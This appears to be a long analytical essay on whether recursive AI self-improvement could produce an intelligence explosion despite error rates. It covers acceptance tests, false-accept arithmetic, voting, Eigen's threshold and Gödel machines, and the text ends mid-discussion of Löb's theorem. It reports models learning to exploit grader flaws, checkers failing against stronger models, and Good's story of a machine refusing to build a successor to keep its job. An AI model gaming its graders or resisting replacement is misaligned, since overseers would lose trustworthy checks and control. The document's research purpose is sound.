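# Could error-prone, specialised AI systems rapidly improve themselves? The intelligence explosion and the objection from error rates

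## The argument for a self-improvement cascade and the objection from error

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then helps build the next one. Some writers expect this process to keep speeding up until machines far exceed human ability, which is known as an intelligence explosion. Others expect it to stall because the systems doing the redesigning make mistakes, know only part of the job, or fail when the job changes. The statistician I. J. Good published the idea in 1959, and it remained a thought experiment for decades. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, judges RSI plausible now that AI systems can program, do mathematics and work coherently for long enough, and notes that AI companies are starting to pursue it.

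### Good's argument

Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture at IBM, is mostly about brains and artificial neurons. Near the end, Good supposes that someone builds a machine good enough to design machines, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. People could then use it to design a better one, and at that point, he wrote, an "explosion" will "clearly occur". He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be much use until it came close to a critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. Today this would be called a forecast of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far above it in months or less.

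The better-known version came six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that all this would happen in the twentieth century.

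Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

1. A machine can match the people who design machines.
2. Designing machines is one of the things it can do.
3. Each new design is also a better designer.
4. The gains do not shrink too fast from one design to the next.
5. The results outrun human understanding.

Good gave some support for the premise about machine ability. He reasoned that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary intellect, doubling the budget would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no argument that the gains would continue, and only asserted it with the words "clearly" in 1959 and "unquestionably" in 1965.

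A cascade is a run of successive redesigns, each made by the product of the one before. Even if every redesign is an improvement, whether the cascade amounts to an explosion depends on how the size of the gains changes. If every redesign adds 10% to ability, fifty of them multiply it more than a hundredfold. If the gain halves each time (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the whole cascade adds about 21%, however long it runs.

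In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply to Good that an explosion need not follow if new ideas get harder to find, or if the process runs short of human labour, data or compute (the processing power used to train models, run them and test ideas). The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the same premise. Another philosopher, David Chalmers, called the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that any rise in intelligence brings a rise of the same proportion in the ability to design intelligent systems. The economist Tom Cunningham records the term in a collection of quotations, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Whether the thesis holds is an empirical question, and Good offered no data on it.

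None of the five premises requires the machine to be sentient, although popular versions of the story often have it become sentient first. The premises require a system that can produce a better design and some way of telling that the design is better, and neither depends on whether the system feels anything. Good wondered whether a machine might feel pain, but he listed this among the ethical problems, along with whether anyone should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete. A proof that computers cannot be conscious would therefore not refute his argument, and even a conscious machine would need engineering ability to start the cascade.

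### What the "self" is

Good also mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His discussion thus already included both a machine that builds a successor and a machine that alters itself. People now use "recursive self-improvement" for both, and for something larger.

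In the narrowest sense, self-improvement means a program editing its own code. With current systems, that mostly means editing the scaffold (the code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent) while leaving the model's trained weights unchanged. *Recursive self improvement is three different things*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this as already under way with coding agents. It distinguishes this from a model understanding its own weights well enough to redesign them deliberately, and acknowledges that nobody knows what level of ability that would take or how fast it would go.

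Self-improvement can also be read more widely to mean that one model trains the next. A second forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, calls this "easy" RSI because it only requires AI systems to replace human AI researchers. In "hard" RSI, a model would change its own architecture while keeping all its memories and goals, which the author suspects may not be possible with neural networks.

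On the widest reading, the system that improves itself is a whole company, including its models, staff, hardware and records of past experiments. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues for this reading because it treats recursive self-improvement as a property of AI and research working together, not of an isolated agent. This reading is also the closest to current practice, and it makes a large difference to any argument about error. When a program patches its own code unattended, a mistake stays in until the program itself catches it. In a company, a proposed change has to pass benchmarks, trial runs and human review before it is kept. "Acceptance test" here means whatever decides whether a change is kept.

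Good saw in 1959 that such a test would be hard to build. He asked how a machine could recognise that it had improved its way of classifying things. He could cite a formula for points that fall into neat clusters, but for anything more general he relied on a preference for simple hypotheses. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) encountered the same difficulty when they surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator determines what "better" means. Nearly all the work they found improves a system against a fixed outside standard, with people auditing the outcome. They found very little work on open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also rewrites the standard.

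People also disagree about how strong the feedback must be to count as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, sorted the rival usages in a note. Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use the term whenever AI feeds back into AI development. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic mean a system that develops its own successor with full autonomy. Cunningham also records that Clark has since allowed for both a "maximalist" version, with the autonomous successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies merely compounds.

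If any feedback counts as RSI, then RSI is already here, but this is not evidence that an explosion is coming, since nearly every technology has contributed to its own improvement. If RSI requires full autonomy, it could arrive and still produce slow progress if the gains shrink. Cunningham and colleagues dropped the term for technical purposes and instead ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating with no further growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is stricter than the usual definition. For most people who fear an explosion, progress that keeps accelerating and leaves human ability far behind would be enough.

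"Takeoff" also has a range of meanings. Paul Christiano, in another passage Cunningham quotes, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. By this economic measure, AI could far exceed human ability inside a laboratory before economic output changed.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) challenges the optimists by asking what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. He points out that much of the recent progress in code and mathematics comes from a training method that rewards a model for answers a computer can check. Progress on checkable tasks need not carry over to the other things a model would have to do to improve itself. He compares a sealed loop to a microphone placed too close to its own speaker, because agents that are all copies of one trained model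 keep feeding each other the same ideas and end up producing noise.

As evidence, he describes an experiment in which models were given the research questions behind papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026, but not the papers themselves. The human researchers then graded the models' attempts. The models handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

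The microphone analogy fits a loop with no outside input. An AI company's loop has outside input, because each trial run returns a result that the model did not make up. The experiment is stronger evidence, but for the narrower claim that the tested agents did one part of research badly. It covered only one generation, so it cannot show what happens to errors over many generations.

### The objection, in three claims

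People who doubt the cascade usually treat several objections as one. The objections come from different writers, and any one of them could be true while the others were false.

**Errors compound.** Each redesign may introduce a mistake, and the flawed system then designs the next version, so flaws accumulate. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Heusser (2026), a software consultant, compares the process to photocopying a photocopy until the original is lost. A blog post with the same title as Favaro and Clark's essay for Anthropic, *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), makes a similar case, treating the loop's speed as the dull risk and its role as "a channel for error" as the interesting one.

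Unlike a photocopier, a redesign process with an acceptance test compares each new version with the original and discards the bad ones, so the errors that matter are the ones that pass the test. The share of harmful changes that pass is the test's false-accept rate. The claim that errors compound is therefore a claim that this rate stays too high, or that lowering it takes too many resources.

Another version of the objection involves no outright errors. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *recursive self improvement is three different things* observed that a system can improve by accumulating patches and workarounds, each one sound, yet become harder to improve with every layer. Lambert makes a similar argument in *Lossy self-improvement*. He says RSI needs a loop that is closed, amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency, and he expects friction to undermine all three conditions.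 Further progress gets harder as models grow more complex, extra agents repeat one another's work, and people still have to decide who gets the compute. He forecasts progress closer to linear than exponential, which is a much milder outcome than collapse.

**Capable machines are specialised.** If every strong AI system is strong only in a particular area, none can redesign a whole system. Nick Szabo has argued for the advantages of specialised machines, and Lambert applies the point to AI research. Agents are good at reducing a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best human researchers balance many measures at once and get many ideas to work together, which he considers a very different skill. He recalls that during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, people were excited about software that would choose model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

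However, even if no single system can redesign the whole, a collection of systems might be able to, just as a team of engineers can design an airliner that no single engineer could.

**General-purpose systems are fragile.** Even if someone built a machine broad enough to work on every part of itself, the objection goes, its breadth would make it less reliable. It would handle familiar cases but fail without warning on new ones, and redesigning an AI system mostly involves new cases.

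Together with the claim about specialisation, this creates a dilemma, because narrow systems are reliable but cannot do the whole job of self-improvement, while the broad systems that could attempt it are unreliable. If both claims are true, a cascade could not start, whereas compounding errors would halt one that was already under way.

### The "bootstrap fallacy"

The dilemma is older than language models. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that many AI researchers of the time called the belief in a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Their doubts followed half a century of disappointment. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, one of the founding events of the field, listed self-improvement among its seven topics, but a series of later learning programs worked for a while and then bogged down. People most often cited Douglas Lenat's programs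 AM and Eurisko, which both "ran out of steam". Hall finds it ironic that these were the usual examples, because they had come closer than anything else to the kind of learning that everyone wanted.

Hall also makes a theoretical argument. Any learning system needs a bias, a built-in preference for some conclusions over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but confines it to a small area, while a weak one keeps the system general but makes it too slow for any problem of real size. Hall calls strong methods brittle and says weak ones fail on anything non-trivial. In this older form of the dilemma, specialised systems are the fragile ones, whereas present-day critics say general systems are, and the two versions call for different evidence.

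Hall himself did not believe it was a fallacy. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, and by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. Individual scientists get stuck in their habits, yet science as a whole shows no sign of an upper limit, because a community can try many biases and keep the ones that fit. Hall concluded that if someone can build a machine with human-level intelligence, someone can build a community of them.

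He still expected a slow takeoff. He thought the feedback could run without limit only once there was a community of machines at the level of research scientists, and that early versions would be "incomplete and full of bugs". He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That forecast has held up poorly. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, according to the company figure that Chen and colleagues cite.

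The failures Hall describes are real, but the systems involved were far weaker than the ones now in question, and failures below some threshold are little evidence of what happens above it. His replies are no more decisive. Evolution and science show that open-ended improvement can happen over millions of years and over centuries, respectively, but not that an AI system can manage it in months.

### What would count as evidence

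The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, started a research programme on recursive self-improvement (RSI) partly because there are no agreed signals for when a system's self-improvement should prompt closer monitoring. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, existing evaluations measure parts of the loop but don't establish how a gain in research ability changes the productivity of later development. However, each of the three claims has testable consequences.

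If errors compound, they should show up over a long run of redesigns. Researchers could measure twenty successive versions, each made by the one before, on both the test used to decide which changes to keep and an independent test. If scores kept rising on the first test but flattened or fell on the second, that would support the claim that errors compound, while steady gains on both would count against it. Two or three generations would settle very little. Researchers should also track the time and compute used for checking, since a process that devotes an ever larger share of them to catching mistakes can stall even if no bad change gets through.

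The objection from specialisation gains support if people keep doing some part of the work, such as choosing which problems to pursue, through several generations of models, and that part comes to limit the speed of the rest. It fails if one system, or a team of narrow ones, takes a redesign from an idea to a finished successor that outperforms the original. The share of code that AI writes is not enough to settle the question, because coding is only one part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for more relevant measures, namely the share of technical advances that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms inside the companies are becoming more efficient.

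The fragility of AI systems can be judged by how often successive models fail at long and unfamiliar tasks. If the best results keep improving while this failure rate hardly changes, that supports the critics' objection. The objection is much weaker if the rate falls with each generation and the systems get better at noticing and undoing their own mistakes. A single spectacular failure is weak evidence either way, because a process that discards bad proposals can tolerate many of them.

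## How errors add up when a system redesigns itself

The claim about compounding errors is the easiest of the objection's three claims to check with arithmetic. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, a single wrong step spoils the job, and nobody checks anything along the way. If each step comes out right 99% of the time, the job succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, but a job of 1,000 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time.

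In a cascade, each step is a redesign. The critic has to assume that every error is fatal and that nothing catches it. Under those assumptions, any fixed error rate above zero will almost certainly end a long enough chain, even if the machine is good at its job.

### An argument borrowed from text generation

The best-known use of this formula is Yann LeCun's argument about language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. This assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called "a very strong assumption" in March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He still told a New York University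 seminar in September 2025 that such models are "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, uses the formula to calculate how quickly errors accumulate. With a 1% error rate per token, half of all outputs contain an error after about 70 tokens, and with a 0.1% rate, after about 700. Language models routinely write much longer coherent texts, so either their error rate per token is tiny or the formula describes them badly. Miranda lists three assumptions that could be wrong: that every token has the same risk of error, that errors occur independently, and that errors are never corrected.

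Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that every token carries equal risk. They collect evidence that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argue that the others become nearly certain as context builds up. If nine tokens in a hundred each carry the 1% risk and the rest carry none, a 100-token answer is right 91% of the time instead of 37%. This account is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

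When a system redesigns itself, the assumption about whether it can repair its errors matters most. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that models reasoning step by step often write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another replies that the problem remains for a model that has only imitated good text, because it has never seen how to recover from its own mistakes, and each mistake takes it further from the text it learned from. That was a fair worry about pure imitation, but it applies less to models that also train on their own attempts, because those attempts include the mistakes.

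Miranda suggests modelling repair as a process with two states, on track and off track. Suppose the system goes off track with probability 1% at each step, as before, but can now get back on track with probability 10% at each step. In the long run, it is on track about 91% of the time, however many steps it takes.

### Adding an acceptance test

An AI company can discard a redesign that makes its system worse. To see how much this helps, suppose that 60% of the changes a system proposes to itself would raise its capability by 5% and the other 40% would lower it by 10%. These invented numbers favour the critic, because a harmful change lowers capability by twice as much as a helpful one raises it.

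If the system keeps every change, 100 proposals produce 60 gains of 5% and 40 losses of 10%. Although most of the changes are improvements, the system ends up with 0.28 of its original capability (1.05^60 × 0.9^40), an average fall of about 1.3% per proposal.

If the system also uses an acceptance test that passes 90% of the good changes and 10% of the harmful ones, it keeps 54 good changes and 4 harmful ones out of 100 proposals. Since 1.05^54 × 0.9^4 is about 9.1, capability rises roughly ninefold over the hundred proposals, or by about 2.2% per proposal, even though the designer is as error-prone as before.

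For capability to grow, the test needs to stop only a little more than a third of the harmful changes. This threshold can be calculated with logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition. A good change adds ln 1.05, or 0.0488, to the logarithm of capability, and a harmful one subtracts 0.1054. If f is the false-accept rate, the good changes that pass the test add an average of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.0488 = 0.0263 per proposal, and the harmful ones subtract 0.4 × f × 0.1054 = 0.0421f. The two cancel when f is about 62%.

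The bar rises if the test also rejects good changes, or if good changes become rare:

| Proposals that would help | Good changes passed | Harmful changes passed | Capability after 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 0.28 times the start |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.53 times |
| 60% | 90% | 80% | 0.48 times |
| 60% | 90% | 10% | 9.1 times |
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 19 times |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 0.46 times |

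In the last row, only one proposal in twenty would help. The test that gave a ninefold rise now gives a decline, because nearly all the proposals it screens are harmful. The break-even false-accept rate drops from 62% to about 2%. A loop that has used up its easy improvements therefore needs a much better test just to avoid getting worse. This connects the error-rate objection to the premise that Good asserted without argument, that the gains don't shrink too fast.

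The arithmetic shows which quantities determine whether capability rises or falls, but it can't give their values for any real system, so it isn't a forecast.

Language model training has a similar threshold. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training in which an unreliable checker grades a model's answers and the ones that score well are reinforced. In their analysis, the outcome depends on the share of right answers the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. Wrong answers take over if the difference is negative and die out if it is positive, in which case noise in the grading only slows their decline. They then trained a small model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted grades, and its accuracy switched between rising and falling where the theory predicted.

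Rad and colleagues' threshold is more lenient than the one in the worked example, because training compares answers with one another, while a cascade multiplies gains and losses of different sizes. A test that passes 90% of good changes and 80% of harmful ones would be good enough for their model but not for the cascade in the table. They also point out that, however good the checker is, their kind of training can only strengthen right answers that the model already sometimes produces. Similarly, an acceptance test only selects among proposals, so it can't help if the designer never produces a good one.

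Actual training runs fit the theory loosely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of unreliable graders. One model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the grades flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training with none flipped. Another collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the simple theory predicts only slower learning.

The review also reports false-accept rates for mathematics answers. In one study, a language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With those rates, capability in the worked example would rise 2.8-fold over 100 proposals instead of ninefold. In a different study, a stricter grader accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, which would give a 5.4-fold rise. When a harmful change lowers capability more than a good one raises it, rejecting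 many good changes is worthwhile if it keeps out most of the harmful ones.

Grading a mathematics answer is much easier than judging a new training method, so real false-accept rates for redesigns could well be higher. They would have to be much higher for the loop in this example to make the system worse instead of better.

### Flaws that an average hides

A tolerable average error rate can hide serious errors on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training runs in which the test suites passed some wrong programs. The wrong programs didn't come to dominate, as the theory predicts for a weak but informative test. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and those bugs clustered on particular tasks.

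The worked example assumed that a harmful change reduces capability by 10%. Suppose instead that each round carries a 1% chance that a flaw passes the test and permanently ruins the system. After 100 rounds only 37% of such systems survive, the same result as in the unchecked chain. If the survivors have improved ninefold, average capability across all the systems, counting ruined ones as zero, is still more than three times its starting level. Anyone looking only at the average would think the process was going well, although nearly two thirds of the systems have been ruined. Keeping survival at 90% over 100 rounds requires a risk of about one in a thousand per round.

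This is the most convincing form of the objection, but it assumes that a flaw can't be undone. If a company keeps earlier versions of its system and notices a flaw in time, it can go back to one of them, so the flaw delays the cascade instead of ending it. The flaws to worry about are those that do lasting harm before anyone notices them, or that are noticed only after several generations have been built on them.

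Harmful changes can also damage the test, for example by corrupting a benchmark or weakening the model that reviews the next proposal. Suppose the test is the same as before, starting with a false-accept rate of 10%, and each harmful change it accepts raises that rate by ten percentage points. If every proposal has its average effect, capability roughly doubles over the first 47 proposals. Then the false-accept rate passes 62% and capability starts to fall, and by the hundredth proposal it is slightly below where it began. For almost half of the run, someone tracking only capability would see no sign that the process was going to fail.

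A test can become less reliable as the system designing its successor becomes more capable, even if the test itself doesn't change. Gupta and Joshi report on a checker that judged answers without a reference solution. It caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Its false-accept rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%, enough to turn growth into decline in the worked example. This is more worrying for optimists than a high error rate would be, because it suggests that a cascade's success could undermine the test it depends on. However, the result covers only one kind of checker, and a company that notices its checker has stopped working can replace it.

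Gupta and Joshi note that most published false-accept rates are measured on a fixed set of answers, while in training the checker grades a model that keeps changing. They conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their frequency. Random errors mostly slow training down, but errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more destructive, because training rewards it for triggering them. In one experiment with arithmetic problems, a grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Agents that learn to exploit a rare error can make it common, so a false-accept rate measured before training may be far too low by the end of it.

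### Voting among unreliable parts

In lectures in 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could work reliably when every part sometimes fails. His answer was redundancy, which means giving the same operation to several parts and taking the majority result. If three parts are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. That is the sum of the 0.1% chance that all three are wrong and the 2.7% chance that exactly two are. Adding more parts lowers the error rate further.

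The part that counts the votes can fail too. Von Neumann showed that with three-way votes, unreliable parts can make a reliable machine only if this part fails less than one time in six. Above that threshold, errors overwhelm the machine however much redundancy it has.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this with language models. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and the experiment allowed no mistakes. They asked a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for one move per call, and sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. The system finished the puzzle without an error.

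If a single answer is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For a model that is right 99.9% of the time and a lead of three votes, voting produces the wrong move about once in a billion. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long chains remain practical. This is a strong reply to the idea that small error rates must make long chains fail.

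The puzzle result is a weaker reply to the objection about redesign. Every move in the puzzle has one correct answer, and the prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from thinking of one, and they tested only whether models could carry one out. Ten good proposals for a better training method might have nothing in common, in which case there would be no majority. Models could vote on whether to accept a given proposal, but that vote would be another acceptance test with its own false-accept rate.

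Voting also depends on the voters' errors being independent. If half of each voter's 10% error rate comes from a cause that affects all three at once, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time instead of 2.8%, and adding voters cannot bring that below 5%. In the puzzle, errors were close to independent, and two separate runs over 10,000 sampled positions never failed on the same one. Even so, a few positions were unusually difficult, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced such shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that these are signs of faulty reasoning.

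AI judges seem to be much less independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, were together worth only about two independent votes. A company that had nine models review each proposed change would get far less protection than it would from nine independent reviewers.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) gives further evidence of shared weaknesses. It sorts the failures of 83 models into 17 categories, and most failures fall into a few of them. On one coding benchmark, two error types account for 86% of the failures of 14 models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of the two types, an assertion error, mostly means that a program gave the wrong output, which can happen for many different reasons. Voting among models fails when they make the same mistake on the same problem, but models that make the same type of mistake on different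 problems can still correct each other.

Checking is least reliable when the designer and the checker make the same errors. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the flaws in other systems' work, and the designer is a copy of the same model. The designer probably avoids most of the flaws it can recognise, so those left in its proposals are mainly ones that neither it nor the checker can recognise. The checker could therefore miss far more than 10% of the flaws in this designer's work.

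*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, reports that models correcting their own work without outside evidence sometimes make it worse, while reliable information about where the errors are can improve it. A company can get outside evidence by running the new code, comparing the result with experimental data, using a differently trained model as the checker, or asking for a formal proof where one is possible. All of these take resources, and some are slow, but each makes the checker less likely to miss a flaw for the same reason the designer did.

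### Copying errors and Eigen's threshold

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen asked a related question about how much information a self-copying molecule can preserve. If the molecule is a string of L letters and copies each one correctly with probability q, it produces a perfect copy with probability q^L, the same formula as LeCun's. If the original reproduces s times as fast as its faulty copies, natural selection preserves it as long as s × q^L is greater than 1.

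With a tenfold advantage, the molecule can be about 230 letters long if the error rate is 1% per letter, and about 2,300 if it is 0.1%. Beyond this limit, known as the error threshold, faulty copies crowd out the original even though it is the fittest molecule present.

Modern cells can have long genomes because they have enzymes that correct copying errors. But the instructions for such an enzyme are longer than a molecule could preserve without error correction. Biologists call this puzzle Eigen's paradox. Critics of the cascade could argue that an AI system, similarly, may need a good checker in order to become capable enough to build one. Life evidently got past this obstacle, though biologists still argue about how. A cascade would start from an easier position, because people have already built tests and can review results themselves.

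The comparison with molecules is misleading in other ways. Software can be copied exactly, and a company can store every earlier version, so those versions remain available if a successor fails. A designer also tries to make changes that help, whereas mutations are random. Finally, Eigen's threshold concerns keeping existing information, but a cascade has to create something better.

The comparison fits best when models train on their own unfiltered output. The blog post *When AI Builds Itself* illustrates this with a simulation that fits a bell curve to 60 samples, draws 60 new samples from that curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. Each round loses on average a sixtieth of the variance, so about half of it is gone after 40 rounds. Rare values disappear first. Mixing in fresh data from the original curve slows the decline, but the post reports that a share of about 10% doesn't stop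 it entirely. The simulation has no acceptance test, so it shows what happens when a process copies without selecting.

### When redesign changes the error rate

So far we have assumed that the designer's error rate stays the same. Successful redesigns could lower it, since a better engineer may make fewer mistakes and build better tests.

Whether the risk rises or falls over time can matter more than where it starts. In the earlier example, the risk of ruin is 1% per round. If it stays constant, 61% of systems survive 50 rounds, and in the long run none do. If it shrinks by 5% each round, about 82% survive no matter how long the process runs, because the remaining risks add up to a finite total. If it grows by 5% each round, only about 12% are left after 50 rounds. Small differences in the trend therefore lead to very different outcomes, and nobody can determine the trend from a single generation.

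In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) give a modest example of errors falling over several rounds. They repeatedly trained a food-delivery company's customer-service model on its own failures. Each new version had to do at least as well as the deployed one in simulated cases and inspections, then pass a comparison with the deployed version on real customers, and then get a person's approval. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, a drop of about a fifth per round. GPT-5.4, the model it was meant to replace, failed in 4.60%.

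The improvement came partly from help outside the loop. A separate, more capable model found the failures and wrote the corrections. The test used the transaction record, not the model's own account, to determine whether a simulated refund had gone through. The falling figure also measures mistakes in customer service, not in redesigning a model. The example shows that an error-prone system can become more reliable through repeated, checked revision, but not that the system gets better at revising.

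Some people doubt that even an AI far more intelligent than any human would ever stop making mistakes. One version of this argument, from AI forums, is that a system can learn facts from books but gains skill at something new by trying it and failing. However capable the system becomes, there is always a harder problem on which it will blunder. It might do everything that humans find difficult without error and still make serious mistakes at the edge of its own ability.

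Other forum users have replied that humans make mistakes too, but this hasn't protected chimpanzees from them. One thinks that errors would almost disappear in a sufficiently intelligent system, because it could rehearse its plans in accurate simulations. But he grants that a system can't fully simulate a mind smarter than itself without building it. Designing a smarter successor is therefore likely to remain at the edge of the designer's ability, however far the cascade has gone.

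I think this makes it unlikely that the error rate for redesigns would fall to zero.

The designer can build a successor and test it before giving it any responsibility, so the designer only has to detect bad results, not foresee them. In the worked example, 4 of the 58 changes that the system keeps are harmful, and its capability still rises ninefold. The forum writer who argued that mistakes would persist expected them to make a superintelligent AI more dangerous, since it could cause a catastrophe by accident as well as on purpose.

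## Whether proof can remove the errors

The arithmetic so far is based on an acceptance test that sometimes passes a harmful change. If a machine could prove each change safe before making it, the false-accept rate would be zero, however many redesigns followed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) suggested this in a draft of his book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008).

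Yudkowsky was answering the worry that a machine with good goals might accidentally damage them while rewriting its own code. He used chip design as his model. A manufacturer can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove the design correct first. A person chooses the intermediate results to aim for, a complex program finds a formal proof of each one, and a simple program checks every step. He thought a capable enough AI might combine these abilities when it modified itself, and so keep its goals stable through many changes. He offered this as one possibility, without working out the details.

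The suggestion relies on the fact that a correct checker makes no mistakes in checking a formal proof, however long the proof is. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so checking a step only requires comparing strings of symbols. A proof of ten billion steps is therefore as reliable as a proof of ten. A human reader who misjudged one step in a million would make about ten thousand mistakes in checking the longer proof.

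Errors could still come from something all the steps share, such as a bug in the checker or faulty hardware. If the hardware made an error once in 10^15 steps, a ten-billion-step check would go wrong about once in 100,000 attempts, and a second check on an independent machine would reduce that to about one in ten billion. But no amount of checking helps if the axioms are false of the real world, or if the theorem doesn't mean what its author thinks.

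### The Gödel machine

Yudkowsky pointed his readers to a design from three years earlier. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, and a proof searcher.
2. The proof searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the machine's own initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
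3. The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more time. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a valid rule, so they can't insert a false step.
4. They also propose rewrites. The search goes on until one of them proves the "target theorem": making this rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
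5. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

Leaving the software as it is includes continuing to search for something better, so a proof of the target theorem also shows that the rewrite is better than waiting for a later one. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. The machine only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the new version.

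If its axioms are true, the Gödel machine is an acceptance test that never passes a harmful change. But it also rejects every good change whose benefit it can't prove with the time and memory it has. In the earlier acceptance-test example, a test that stopped all harmful changes but passed only a tenth of the good ones would raise capability by about a third over 100 proposals, while the imperfect test would raise it ninefold. The stricter test would have to pass about three quarters of the good changes to do as well.

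Schmidhuber is untroubled by this, because if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". That reply is weak because engineers constantly adopt changes they can't prove useful. They can try the changes and measure what happens.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. The agent is considering whether to switch on a successor that uses the same rule and axioms.

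1. The agent can't list the successor's future actions, since the point of building it is that it will find things its maker hasn't thought of. The agent knows only that the successor will have a proof from T that each action is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove from T that any action T proves safe really is safe.
3. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P itself.
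4. If the agent could prove the statement in step 2 for every action, T would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones, and its proofs of safety would be worthless.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Suppose the system proves "if P is provable, then P". Using a technique of Gödel's, we can write a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". We can then argue inside the system. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By the assumption, P is true. So if L is provable, P is true, which is the content of L. The system has now proved L, so L is provable, and P follows.

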